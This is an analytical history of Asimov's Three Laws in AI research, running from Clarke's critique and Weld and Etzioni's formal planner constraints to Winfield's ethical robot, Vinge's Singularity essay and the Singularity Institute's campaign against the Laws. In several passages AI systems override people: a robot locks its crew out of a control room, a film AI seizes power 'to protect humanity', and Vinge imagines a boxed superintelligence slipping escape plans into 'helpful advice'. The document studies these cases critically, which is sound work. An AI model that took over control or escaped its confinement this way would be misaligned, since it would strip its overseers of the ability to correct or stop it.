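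A robot needs judgement to apply the Laws even when their wording is clear. In "Robbie", the robot snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. A strict reading of the First Law forbids hurting her at all, so the robot has to compare a small harm with a large one. Clarke pointed out that the comparison gets harder when the harms are uncertain and fall on different people. Suppose one action carries a 90% chance of bruising somebody and the alternative a 1% chance of killing somebody else. The better choice depends on how many bruises are as bad as a death, which the Laws don't specify. If a death is as bad as 50 bruises, the alternative is better, because its expected harm is 0.5 bruises against 0.9. If a death is as bad as 1,000 bruises, the alternative's expected harm is 10 bruises, so the first action is better.

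Clarke's example of deadlock is "Runaround", where two Laws balance each other, but he noted that one Law alone can produce a deadlock if two people are in equal danger. Asimov returned to the problem in *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), where older robots can freeze when two options look equally bad, while newer ones pick one "in a completely unpredictable way" and stick to it. Clarke recommended something similar for real machines. He also found a gap that Asimov seems to have missed. In "Robot Dreams", somebody tells a robot not to move, speak or hear until it hears its name. If the Laws stop working while a robot waits, an attacker could disable a robot guard by telling it to wait.

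Somebody also has to audit the robots, to check that each one has the Laws and that nobody has tampered with them. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots keep rescuing people from brief and fairly harmless radiation, so officials obtain some that lack the clause against allowing harm through inaction. This change makes murder possible. A robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then choose to let it fall on him.

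The Laws also give robots grounds for taking control. In "Reason" (1941), a robot on a space station decides that it is a superior being and can hold an energy beam more steadily than people can, so it keeps the crew out of the control room. The First Law justifies doing so because an unsteady beam would hurt people. Clarke connected this with deadlock. A robot that can resolve a deadlock itself is less likely to freeze, but it also makes more decisions without anyone's approval.

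Finally, Clarke doubted that people could adapt old robots to new needs. In Asimov's short stories, the manufacturer only leases its robots and withdraws each one after 25 years at most. Clarke thought that real owners would want to modify their machines, and that modifying old software is at least ten times as hard as writing new software. Values would be especially hard to change because they would be scattered throughout the program. A later society that cared more about animals might be left with robots that protected only people. Clarke added that old robots would resist destruction under the Third Law, but this seems to contradict his earlier observation that the Second Law obliges a robot to accept an order to be dismantled.

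### More laws, and a verdict

In the second part of the article Clarke wrote down the extra rules that Asimov's robots appear to follow. The full set, in order of rank apart from the last, is:

- **Meta-Law:** a robot may act only if the Laws govern its actions.
- **Law Zero:** Asimov's Zeroth Law, about harm to humanity.
- **Law One:** Asimov's First Law, subject to the higher Laws.
- **Law Two:** a robot must obey people, and also any robot placed over it, subject to the higher Laws.
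- **Law Three:** it must protect any robot placed over it, and itself, subject to the higher Laws.
- **Law Four:** it must carry out the duties in its program, subject to the higher Laws.
- **Procreation Law:** it may not help to design or make a robot that the Laws do not govern.

Each addition closes a gap in the original laws. Without Law Four, an owner would have to keep giving a robot orders for its ordinary work. Without the Procreation Law, a robot could obey every other law and still build a robot that obeyed none of them. But the list doesn't address every problem Clarke had found. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), a character points out that the First Law covers only harm that a robot knows about. A murderer can tell one robot to put a chemical in a glass of milk and another to serve it, without either knowing that the milk will poison someone.

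In *The New Laws of Robotics?*, Porcino reprints Clarke's extended set and calls it an attempt to fix the Laws. He objects that it would need a way to prove that no combination of inputs could make the software break a rule. The objection is a good one, but Clarke didn't intend the set as a fix. Clarke wrote that the need for more laws "serves as a warning", because any realistic set would be more complicated than Asimov's and would bring new problems.

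Clarke concluded that Asimov's stories, taken together, disprove the idea that Asimov began with. In his view, no set of rules that people write for robots can be relied on to keep them under control. Fiction can support part of this conclusion, because one coherent case in which a set of rules fails, even an invented one, is enough to refute the claim that the rules always work. But Clarke's conclusion is about rules in general, and the stories test only Asimov's rules and a few variants. His statement that many of the weaknesses are "likely" to appear in any code of conduct for robots is more careful and better supported. Asimov had also promised less than Clarke assumed, because he thought of the Laws as safety valves, which sometimes fail.

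Clarke's practical advice was mostly for people. He suggested that designers use the Laws as guidelines for their own work, which would make them duties for engineers instead of a program for robots. He noted, for example, that the Laws protect everybody equally and give a robot's owner no special claim, whereas most computer systems serve whoever paid for them. He also wanted legislators to decide in advance who would be liable for harm, and he wanted people to keep making any decision that nobody could fully specify.

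Clarke took his cases from Asimov's stories but explained many of them with ideas from elsewhere. Programmers already knew about Trojan horses and the cost of maintaining old software, and philosophers had long discussed Buridan's ass, which starves between two equal piles of hay. The stories helped most by putting all these faults into one imaginary system, so that readers could see how fixing one fault, such as deadlock, may worsen another.

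### Weld and Etzioni write part of the First Law in logic

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to turn part of the First Law into something a program could check. They were computer scientists at the University of Washington who worked on "softbots", software robots that carry out tasks by giving commands to a computer. They subtitled the paper "a call to arms" and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe. They asked four questions:

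1. How should one define "harm" formally?
2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions without needing an impractical amount of computation?
3. What should it do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm?
4. When should it stop a person from harming herself?

Weld and Etzioni gave technical answers to the first three questions and sketched an answer to the last. Their two opening examples show the kind of harm they meant. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A softbot, or software robot, told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files.

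Both are literal-wish stories, much closer to "The Monkey's Paw" than to "Runaround". Weld and Etzioni credited Asimov with being the first to ask how to stop machines from harming us while obeying us, and did not mention Wiener. Asimov did offer them a rule that the wish stories lacked, one that allows the servant to refuse.

Weld and Etzioni built their version of the First Law into a planner, a program that takes a description of the world, a goal, and a list of possible actions with their effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A person uses two kinds of constraint to tell the planner which conditions to protect.

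The stronger is `dont-disturb(C)`, where C is a condition such as "this file is private". Write W₀ for the world before the plan starts and Wⱼ for the world after the plan's j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies the constraint if, for every j from 1 to n and every substitution θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in the world on its left, and θ replaces the variables in C with specific values, such as a file name. The formula means that every instance of C that was true at the start must still be true after each action. The agent is responsible only for damage it causes. If one of a user's private files is already open to everyone, the agent doesn't have to close it, but it may not open any of the others.

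The weaker constraint is `restore(C)`. If G is the user's goal and Wₙ is the world at the end of the plan, the plan satisfies the constraint if, for every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then either Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Under `restore`, the agent may make a condition C false for a while, provided that C is true again when it finishes. It can therefore decompress a file, print it and compress it again. C may stay false if the goal requires it. Weld and Etzioni called an agent that respects `dont-disturb` "safe" and one that respects `restore` "tidy".

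The ranking is strict, with `dont-disturb` at the top, then the user's goal, then `restore`. An agent will disobey an order rather than break a `dont-disturb` constraint, but it will leave a mess if it can't carry out the order any other way. Weld and Etzioni followed Asimov in putting safety above orders, but they added tidiness, which has no counterpart in his Laws, and left out the Third Law. By ranking the constraints instead of weighing them, they avoided the kind of balance that trapped Speedy.

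### Deleting a file safely

To protect files that have no backup, a user could write:

`dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

For each f, this condition holds if f has a copy on tape, still exists as a file, or both. Deleting a file that has no copy on tape would make both parts false.

Suppose the agent has orders to free disk space and considers deleting `paper.tex`. Before it adds any action to a plan, the planner compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out when they would conflict. In this case they conflict if `paper.tex` is not on tape, and it isn't. The planner then has four options:

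1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage. This would apply if `paper.tex` had already gone, but it still exists.
2. **Confront.** Some actions have a harmful effect only under certain conditions, and the planner can make sure that those conditions don't hold. If a clean-up command deleted drafts only when a "purge" setting was on, for instance, the agent could turn the setting off first. But the delete command always deletes, so this doesn't help.
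3. **Evade.** The planner can add a step that keeps the protected condition true in another way. Here it can copy `paper.tex` to tape.
4. **Refuse.** The planner can reject the action and look for another way to free the space.

Evading works if the steps come in the right order. After the agent copies the file to tape, both parts of the condition are true, and the copy keeps the condition true after the agent deletes the original. If the agent deleted the file first, the condition would be false after that step, which would be a violation whatever the agent did next. If the agent has no tape drive, it has to refuse to delete the file, and if it finds no other way to free the space, it does not carry out the order.

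Each check takes little computation. The amount grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint, so checking an action with one effect against a constraint with two parts takes about two comparisons. Searching for a whole plan may take much more computation. If the constraints rule out all the short plans, the planner may have to search through much longer ones, and it may never stop.

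The planner first finds a safe way to reach the goal, then adds steps to clean up, leaving out any cleanup it can't manage. If two methods would reach the goal and the planner happens to choose the one that leaves a permanent mess, it doesn't go back and try the other. Weld and Etzioni reported that this never happened in the cases they had investigated. They thought this was because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse.

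### What "harm" lost in translation

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions that were standard in planning research at the time. The agent starts with complete and correct knowledge of everything relevant about the world. Nothing changes except through its own actions, and each action has exactly the effects on its list. None of these assumptions holds in an ordinary office. If the tape is blank, or a colleague reuses it, the agent may delete the only copy of the paper by following a plan it had correctly proved safe.

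Even if the assumptions hold, Weld and Etzioni define "harm" much more narrowly than Asimov did. Asimov's First Law is about injury to people, which his robots have to recognise for themselves. In "Liar!", a telepathic robot even counts hurt feelings as injury, so it tells people what they want to hear. In Weld and Etzioni's system, a harm is a change to a condition that somebody specified in advance, and the logic doesn't represent how much that condition matters to anyone. The constraint about tapes protects a forgotten temporary file as strongly as a doctoral thesis, and the system doesn't guard against the oil slick on the highway unless somebody adds a constraint about oil.

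Weld and Etzioni's version also leaves out degrees of harm. A robot under a `dont-disturb` constraint against hurting the girl in "Robbie" could not knock the breath out of her to save her from the tractor. They could have given the agent a utility function, which ranks whole states of the world from better to worse. They decided against it mainly because an agent that looks for the best plan may have to examine every plan, whereas theirs could stop at the first acceptable one. They also admitted that their constraints could not deal with resources an agent has to use up, such as the eggs in an omelette, where the question is how many to break.

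The largest loss is the First Law's clause about inaction. Weld and Etzioni pointed out that any set of `dont-disturb` constraints is consistent, because an agent that does nothing breaks none of them. Under Asimov's First Law, doing nothing can be a violation, so two people in danger at once can leave a robot with no acceptable option. Weld and Etzioni avoided this kind of dilemma by leaving out the duty to rescue.

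Weld and Etzioni considered restoring the First Law's clause against allowing harm through inaction. A constraint could name the people it applied to, so that an agent would also try to prevent damage by a user called Sam, or by everyone. But the agent wouldn't know what Sam was trying to do, and might tidy up while he was still working. It might also neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. They expected users to find this vigilance "extremely annoying". The officials in "Little Lost Robot" wanted to remove the same clause because their robots kept interrupting people's work.

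*AutoRT* (2024), a system that uses AI models to direct groups of robots, has a "constitution" based on the Laws but also leaves out the words "through inaction", partly because its robots could do so little. It ranks self-protection above obedience, since people were more likely to ask for tasks that would damage the robots than to need protection from them. Under that ranking, Speedy would have stayed away from the selenium pool. The more specific rules under these three, such as those against handling knives or lifting anything heavier than a book, probably prevent more accidents.

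Weld and Etzioni took their central question and the priority of safety over orders from Asimov, and their method from planning research. Planners already checked whether one step of a plan would undo the work of another, and Weld and Etzioni extended this check to conditions that a user wanted to protect. They named earlier researchers who had worked on similar ideas, called "goal conflict" and "clean up plans". They wanted to show what technical problems the First Law raises, and did not claim that theirs was the right way to formalise it. They succeeded, partly because their version leaves out so much of the Law.

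### Who answered the call

Pynadath and Tambe (2001) replied directly in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms*. They studied agents that work in teams with people and have to decide when to act alone and when to hand a decision to a person. The classical planner assumed that every action has a predictable result. They replaced it with a Markov decision process, in which each action can lead to various outcomes with known probabilities and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value.

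In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe add four types of safety constraint, which forbid or require certain behaviour whatever the agent calculates to be best. Suppose an office agent values cancelling a meeting at 8 and asking its user first at 6. Without a constraint, it cancels. If the user forbids it to cancel without asking, it must take the option worth 6, giving up 2 in value for the guarantee that it will ask. Pynadath and Tambe proved that their algorithm enforces such constraints correctly, and they reported results from agents in real use. Because their constraints can require behaviour as well as forbid it, they restore a little of what Weld and Etzioni had dropped. Requirements also make conflict possible again, since one user may demand what another has forbidden.

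*Asimovian Multiagents*, which Tambe later wrote with Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues, applied the Laws to teams of people and software agents. So the call to arms started at least a small line of research that openly used Asimov's name.

Its connection with recent work on side effects is much less clear. In this research, a side effect is a change that an AI system makes although its goal didn't call for it, as with the deleted LaTeX files. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues took up the problem for classical planning in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), and wrote that goals with missing details seemed to be "an overlooked topic" in that field. They introduced the problem with a robot that breaks a vase, from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, and with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that kills everyone between it and a cup of coffee. Their introduction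 mentions neither Asimov nor Weld and Etzioni, which suggests that they came to the problem through other work, though they may have known the 1994 paper.

One reason may be that an algorithm for a classical planner would have been of little direct use to most researchers studying side effects. According to *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), nearly all the recent research on side effects uses Markov decision processes or something similar.

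Klassen and colleagues brought the victims back into the analysis by counting the goals that a plan puts out of reach for others, as well as every unrequested change. In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't cross the oil. The direct route blocks three goals that a beaver and a raccoon might have. If the truck cleans some of the squares on its way, it blocks only one. Nobody has to list oil as a harm beforehand, because the method counts its effect on the animals' possible goals, but somebody still has to specify those goals.

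### Winfield's robots at the edge of a hole

Twenty years after Weld and Etzioni's call to arms, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that could break the First Law by failing to act. *Towards an Ethical Robot* describes a small wheeled robot with a "consequence engine", a simulation of the robot and its surroundings. The robot runs the simulation while it moves to predict the results of each possible action. On Robohub, Winfield called the engine a "governor" because it rules out actions but doesn't steer the robot.

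They explained the idea with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole. The engine scores each outcome for danger, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
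| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot then chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is safest for the person. In the table the person's scores differ, so the robot moves ahead and to the right, even though this means a collision.

This matches the First Law only loosely, though Winfield and colleagues thought it did so "remarkably well". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or to stand by while one comes to harm, and it doesn't cover cases where the robot can avoid only one of these. Winfield's robot resolves the conflict by choosing the smaller number, as Robbie did with the tractor. Its rule also doesn't limit what it will sacrifice. The robot would destroy itself to spare a person a slight bump if standing still left the person with a danger of 1 and an alternative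 lowered this to 0 at a danger of 10 to the robot.

In the experiments, a robot called A, after Asimov, had to cross an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres and avoid a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot, H, stood in for the person. H could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole. Every half second, A's engine simulated about 30 possible moves. The simulator ran roughly 600 times faster than real time, fast enough to follow each move for ten seconds.

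The team ran three sets of trials. When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. Whenever H headed for the hole, A turned off its course, drove close enough to make H swerve away, and then went on to its own destination. The test was easy in some respects, because A relied on an overhead tracking system to locate everything, its simulations ran on a nearby laptop, and H always swerved when A came near, which a person might not do.

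Asimov had little influence on the design. The team drew on earlier robots that simulated themselves, including a four-legged one that learned to walk again after damage, and they used an existing simulator. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield (2014) wrote that they had set out to test a consequence engine and had ended up with a robot that, "remarkably", appeared to follow Asimov's First and Third Laws. On Robohub he explained that the engine could work with any definition of a bad action, whether Asimov's or the one in a safety standard for personal care robots. It would therefore have worked without the Laws. The paper says that nobody had seriously proposed making real robots "three-laws safe", although Weld and Etzioni had called for agents that obey at least the First Law.

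Other researchers have also used the Laws as a set of rules that every reader already knows. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), Vanderelst and Winfield put all three Laws into a humanoid robot in 2018 and gave it goals that conflicted with the Laws. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a similar set-up, with a robot that can intercept a person walking towards danger. The researchers used the Laws as a "test code of ethics" despite what they call the Laws' "obvious shortcomings".

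After two successful trials, Winfield's team felt that the paper needed more than a working robot, so they added a second stand-in, H2, and had both approach the hole at about the same time. In 33 runs, A saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times (42%), although Winfield wrote that there was clearly time to save one. The videos showed that A failed because it would start towards one robot, detect the danger to the other, and turn. In one run it had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds, was still undecided at 7.6, and had missed its chance by 10.5.

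The cause was probably that A's engine started afresh every half second and kept no memory of its last choice. This had helped in the easier trial, with one robot to save, because each new simulation began from H's actual position and so corrected small errors in A's predictions. With two robots to save, it also let A change its decision every half second. The team had also programmed the pull towards a robot in danger as a kind of force that varied from place to place, a common technique in robotics. Two equal pulls can cancel, as they do for Speedy on Mercury. A did better than Speedy only because real robots never start at exactly the same moment or from exactly the same spot, and these small differences often settled the choice.

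One reader replied to Winfield's post by quoting the passage from *The Robots of Dawn* in which Asimov's newer robots choose at random and stick to their choice. Clarke had quoted the same passage in 1993. Winfield's team had deliberately left out any such rule, partly because they wanted a balanced dilemma and partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide whom a robot saves. That is a good reason not to program a preference for H over H2, but a robot that chose at random and kept going would not need one, and it would probably have saved somebody in most of those 14 runs.

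## The Singularity Institute against the Three Laws, 1993–2008

Winfield's robot and Weld and Etzioni's softbots were simple enough that people could inspect them and correct their mistakes. Asimov's Laws raise other problems when the machine is more intelligent than the people who would have to correct it. Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught computer science in San Diego, considered that case in 1993, and in 2004 the Singularity Institute campaigned against the Laws.

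### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biological improvements to the human mind. He called its arrival "the Singularity", a point beyond which our existing ways of understanding the world would stop working.

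Vinge took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good. He quoted Good's passage on it, stopping just before the remark about taking science fiction seriously, and wrote that Good had described the runaway process but had not pursued its "most disturbing consequences". Good had hoped that a docile machine would explain how to control it. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be our tool than people are the tools of rabbits or robins.

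Vinge drew on the experience of writing fiction rather than on any particular plot. He suggested that "hard" science-fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, may have been the first to feel the effect of the Singularity. They could once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead. Now, he wrote, they felt "an opaque wall across the future", because careful extrapolation soon led to things they could not know. Novelists have to decide what each character does next, and they cannot do that reliably for a character far more intelligent than they are.

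This is good evidence of novelists' limits but weak evidence that a Singularity is coming, because writers would struggle to portray superhuman minds even if nobody could ever build one. Writers can also work around the problem. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge invented a galaxy whose physics limits how intelligent anything can become in certain regions, which let him include characters his readers could follow.

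Nine of the thirty numbered sources in Vinge's essay are works of fiction, two of them his own. Most only illustrate a point. For example, he cited Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* for its law against building thinking machines, but his argument that such laws would fail doesn't depend on the novel. He expected them to fail because automation brings such a large advantage that somebody else would build the machines.

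Asimov's Laws mattered more to Vinge. The nanotechnology engineer K. Eric Drexler had suggested that people could use superhuman machines safely by physically confining them or building rules into them. Vinge thought physical confinement would fail. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose masters thought a million times more slowly than they did, so that a prisoner had a year to think for every 32 seconds that passed for the masters. Over years of thought, he argued, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to escape.

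Vinge equated built-in rules with Asimov's Laws. He called them a wonderful dream of a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities. But he thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. Unlike Clarke's criticisms, Vinge's objection would hold even if the Laws worked perfectly, provided that safety does reduce ability and that the people who choose the machine don't bear the consequences of its accidents. He gave no evidence for either condition. An army in a race with an enemy might accept the risk, but a family buying a household robot would have good reason to pay for the rules.

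### *Creating Friendly AI*

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, helped found the Singularity Institute at twenty. A year later, his almost book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how programmers might build an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, even after it has improved itself far beyond human ability. He therefore rejected any safeguard that would work only while the AI remained weak or believed something false.

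In his glossary, Yudkowsky dismissed "Asimov Laws" as "a blatantly anthropomorphic literary device, nothing more". Trying to control an AI with them, he wrote, would be like trying to build a starship with the warp drive from *Star Trek*. One of his reasons was that an AI's decisions come from its thoughts, which programmers cannot specify in advance. Whether this is true depends on the machine. Weld and Etzioni had specified which actions their planner must reject, but it worked with a fixed list of concepts that people had written. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that would rewrite its own code, so a programmer's rule about "harm" might have nothing stable to refer to.

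He also objected that the Laws treat the AI as an enemy. They were meant to control an unfriendly will, while he thought the task was to create a friendly one. He called the habit behind them the "adversarial attitude", which leads us to expect an AI to behave like a person who might rebel or betray us. He blamed films such as *The Matrix* and *Terminator 2* for spreading it.

To show where this expectation goes wrong, Yudkowsky imagined somebody punching an AI on the nose. A person would feel the urge to hit back. A very young AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. A more experienced one might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it ought to punch itself occasionally. To decide to hit back, it would have to work out that the attacker meant to hurt it, and that people hit less often when they expect a blow in return. Evolution gave people all this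 as an instinct with many parts that work together, and Yudkowsky thought such an instinct would not appear in a program by accident.

Yudkowsky explained rebellion in the same way. People evolved to resent low status because status helped decide who got food and mates in ancestral tribes. An AI has no such ancestors, so he found stories about resentful machines "outright silly". This is a strong reply to the usual rebellion story, but a weaker one to *R.U.R.*, in which a scientist gave the robots their irritability. An AI might also pick up human reactions from human writing without evolving them, a possibility Yudkowsky considered in a footnote. He wrote that a fairly stupid AI could find the idea of punching back in literature, but it might just as easily try to strangle its attacker or burst into tears.

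Yudkowsky still thought AI could be dangerous. In another footnote, he described a traffic-control AI whose only goal is to get people to places on time, and which might therefore start running over pedestrians. It would do this without hostility, because it has no notion that running them over is bad. The traffic controller has the same fault as Wiener's bottle factory, and Yudkowsky wanted readers to worry about this kind of danger.

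He was wary of literal-wish stories too. He pictured a wish as a region containing all its possible interpretations, which all fit the letter of the wish, though only those near the centre also fit its spirit. In what he called the "diabolic" version, a resentful djinn deliberately picks from the edge. In the "golemic" version, the servant cannot tell the centre from the edge and picks more or less at random. His golems polish dishes until they are as thin as paper and dig ditches ten miles long, examples he admitted stealing from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*. By this distinction, the monkey's paw in Wiener's tales is diabolic and the apprentice's broom is golemic.

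People often respond to both versions by wording the wish more carefully. Yudkowsky thought this missed the real problem. He pointed out that someone who decides to cross a street does not worry about mistaking the decision for an order to pave it over. He wanted an AI that would have the wish itself, which he called "unity of will". Such an AI could change its own values but would not want to, just as Gandhi could have chosen to be evil but cared about the people he would have hurt. The street example shows that a mind can have this property but not how to build one, because a person already has the human aims and common sense that programmers would have to find a way to supply.

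The contrast with Asimov is less sharp than Yudkowsky made it. Asimov wanted engineers to build robots that could not help being sympathetic, which is close to a friendly will. But in "Little Lost Robot", his robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, explains that all normal life resents domination and that only the First Law keeps robots slavish, which is the arrangement Yudkowsky objected to. Yudkowsky also kept something like the First Law. He wanted a well-designed AI to have a precautionary rule against attacking a person, "even if it looks like a good idea at the time", but he meant the AI to see the need for such safeguards and agree to them.

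### "3 Laws Unsafe"

Three years later, the film *I, Robot* gave the Institute a chance to put its case to the public. The film took its title and its Laws from Asimov, and 20th Century Fox was due to release it on 16 July 2004. In May, the Institute appealed for volunteers to help with a website. In the appeal, reproduced in the blog post *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), it described the Laws as a popular view of how to construct moral AI and acknowledged that Asimov often explored their failures. The Institute hoped to "advance the Asimov tradition of deconstructing the 3 Laws".

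Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director, announced the site the day before the film opened. In *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, Emerson (2004) claimed that people often saw the Laws as a reasonable way to guide future AI, and called the constraints in the film "extremely dangerous and excessively lacking". The site would offer articles by several authors, weekly polls, a blog, a newsletter and a reading list. This time he did not mention that Asimov had written about the Laws' failures, so readers who knew only the Laws could have thought the criticism was new.

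Emerson named nobody who held the view he attacked. Yudkowsky had mentioned in 2001 that an absolute ban on killing has a strong instinctive appeal. In 2011 a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, began with the observation that many people thought rules like Asimov's would solve the problem. These are plausible impressions of what other people believe, but the engineers who used the Laws before 2004 had mostly treated them as a problem to study.

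The film also made much the same case as the campaign. Its central computer reasons from the Laws that it must take control to protect humanity from itself, so viewers saw the Laws go wrong. The Institute could still explain why such failures happen and offer something better. In place of the Laws, Emerson promised "advanced technical research for creating a mind that is humane in nature". This goal doesn't answer the specific faults that Clarke had found. Emerson didn't explain, for example, how a humane mind would choose between two people in equal danger. *Creating Friendly AI* went into far more detail, but nobody had built what it described.

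Most of the campaign's early audience was probably already interested in technology. Emerson sent the announcement to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, and to the Extropy list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. The popular blog Boing Boing (2004) carried a notice on the day of the film's release. On Physics Forums, a user called Ontoplankton recommended the site and pointed out that Asimov's own stories show how easily robots can misinterpret the Laws. None of these notices gives visitor numbers or shows that the campaign changed anyone's mind.

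The plan had already started an argument on the Extropy list in May about whether the wording of the Laws could keep a fixed meaning. One member, Mike Lorrey, argued that even programming languages regularly add to the definitions of their commands. Tymes (2004), in *"3 Laws Unsafe" by the Singularity Institute*, replied that some commands, such as "and", never change their meaning for computers, but agreed that the Laws are written in human language, which does change. This is a fair criticism of Asimov's word "harm" and equally of Emerson's word "humane".

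### Stories as evidence

When Yudkowsky tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time they first compared it to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argued that this comparison was a mistake even for people who know the stories are invented.

His argument began with the difference between stories and forecasts. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had pointed out that humanity might be much more likely to die out suddenly than to fight off an army of robots, but that the sudden ending "wouldn't be much fun to watch". Stories therefore contain more battles and survivors than a realistic forecast would.

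Correcting for this would not be enough, because stories do not contain probabilities. Even if a character is ignorant, the author has to choose one version of events and fill in the details. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which the hero carries a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Every detail that makes a scene more vivid also makes it less likely to come true. If a plot has ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

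A vivid scenario also keeps people from looking for others. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely futures and each bit of evidence rules out half of those remaining. Eight bits reduce the 1,024 to four, and two more leave one, so most of the evidence goes into finding the few possibilities worth discussing. Someone who begins by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked out one future without first gathering that evidence. In Yudkowsky's own illustration, the scenario needs 100 bits of evidence and the questioner skips 98 of them.

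The story then shapes which questions people ask. People who start from *The Matrix* imagine marching robot armies, and ask who will win and whether AIs will really be like that. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of mind are possible, or how the future depends on the way people build the first AI. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like the film *2001* or the film *A.I.* He compared this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, as if there were no other choices.

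People remember fictional events as if they had happened somewhere else. Nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But when Yudkowsky talked about building a very intelligent AI, people asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. By "fictional evidence" he meant stories that people don't believe but still use as historical cases.

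Yudkowsky admitted that he had also treated fiction as evidence. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, somebody suggested that Vinge did not expect links between brains and computers to increase intelligence much, citing Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has the most advanced technology of the travellers but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realised what he was saying. Vinge had chosen to write Tunç that way, perhaps only because the plot needed it, and there are no facts about Tunç to learn from. The anecdote is convincing because Yudkowsky had been criticising film AIs since 2001 and still made the mistake.

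It does not show how often other people make it. Yudkowsky based his argument about films on research in which a glimpse of a single word influenced people's estimates of probability, and he asked how much more havoc a two-hour film might cause. His suggestion that films have a larger effect is a guess, and testing it would take studies of audiences and of how the public sees AI.

### What a story can still do

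Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that people can use the thinking that fiction writers have already done without claiming that the stories are true. He answered that relying on other people's imaginations stops us from using our own, and he considered this the most damaging effect.

But a story can supply a hypothesis without being evidence for it. Readers of "Runaround" can learn that balanced drives are worth checking for, and Winfield's trials with two robots in danger later provided real observations. A story also doesn't need probabilities if it is used only as a counterexample, as Clarke used Asimov's. Yudkowsky's traffic controller has none either, and it is still a good example of what can go wrong.

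This reply doesn't fully answer his point about the search. A story adds one hypothesis to the list, but authors choose their plots partly for entertainment, so a list drawn only from fiction will be strange. People who take an idea from a story would also need to look for alternatives that nobody has filmed, and then argue for or against each without relying on the story. Yudkowsky allowed that Vinge's choice about Tunç could be some evidence of what Vinge expected. How strong that evidence is depends on who the author is and why he made the choice. Vinge knew a good deal about computers, but he may have made the choice partly to suit the novel.

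### Fiction in the chapter on global risk

By August 2006, a year before that essay, Yudkowsky had drafted a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković were editing for Oxford University Press. In the chapter, published as Yudkowsky (2008), he uses fiction mainly as an example of bad reasoning.

In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) described how Agent Smith, the cool artificial intelligence in *The Matrix*, eventually shows his disgust with humanity through the same facial expression people everywhere use. He also discussed old magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. He suggested that the artist treated the woman's attractiveness as a fact about her that the insect would notice too, without asking what an insect would find attractive.

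These examples show that artists made the error, but not that audiences share it. For evidence about audiences, Yudkowsky cited a psychology experiment by Barrett and Keil. They told people stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. The participants knew this, but still tended to treat the computer like a person when they answered questions about the stories or retold them. An earlier group had done the same with God, to a greater degree. This is better evidence than a magazine cover because it comes from readers, and it suggests that people might humanise machines even if Hollywood had never made a film about them.

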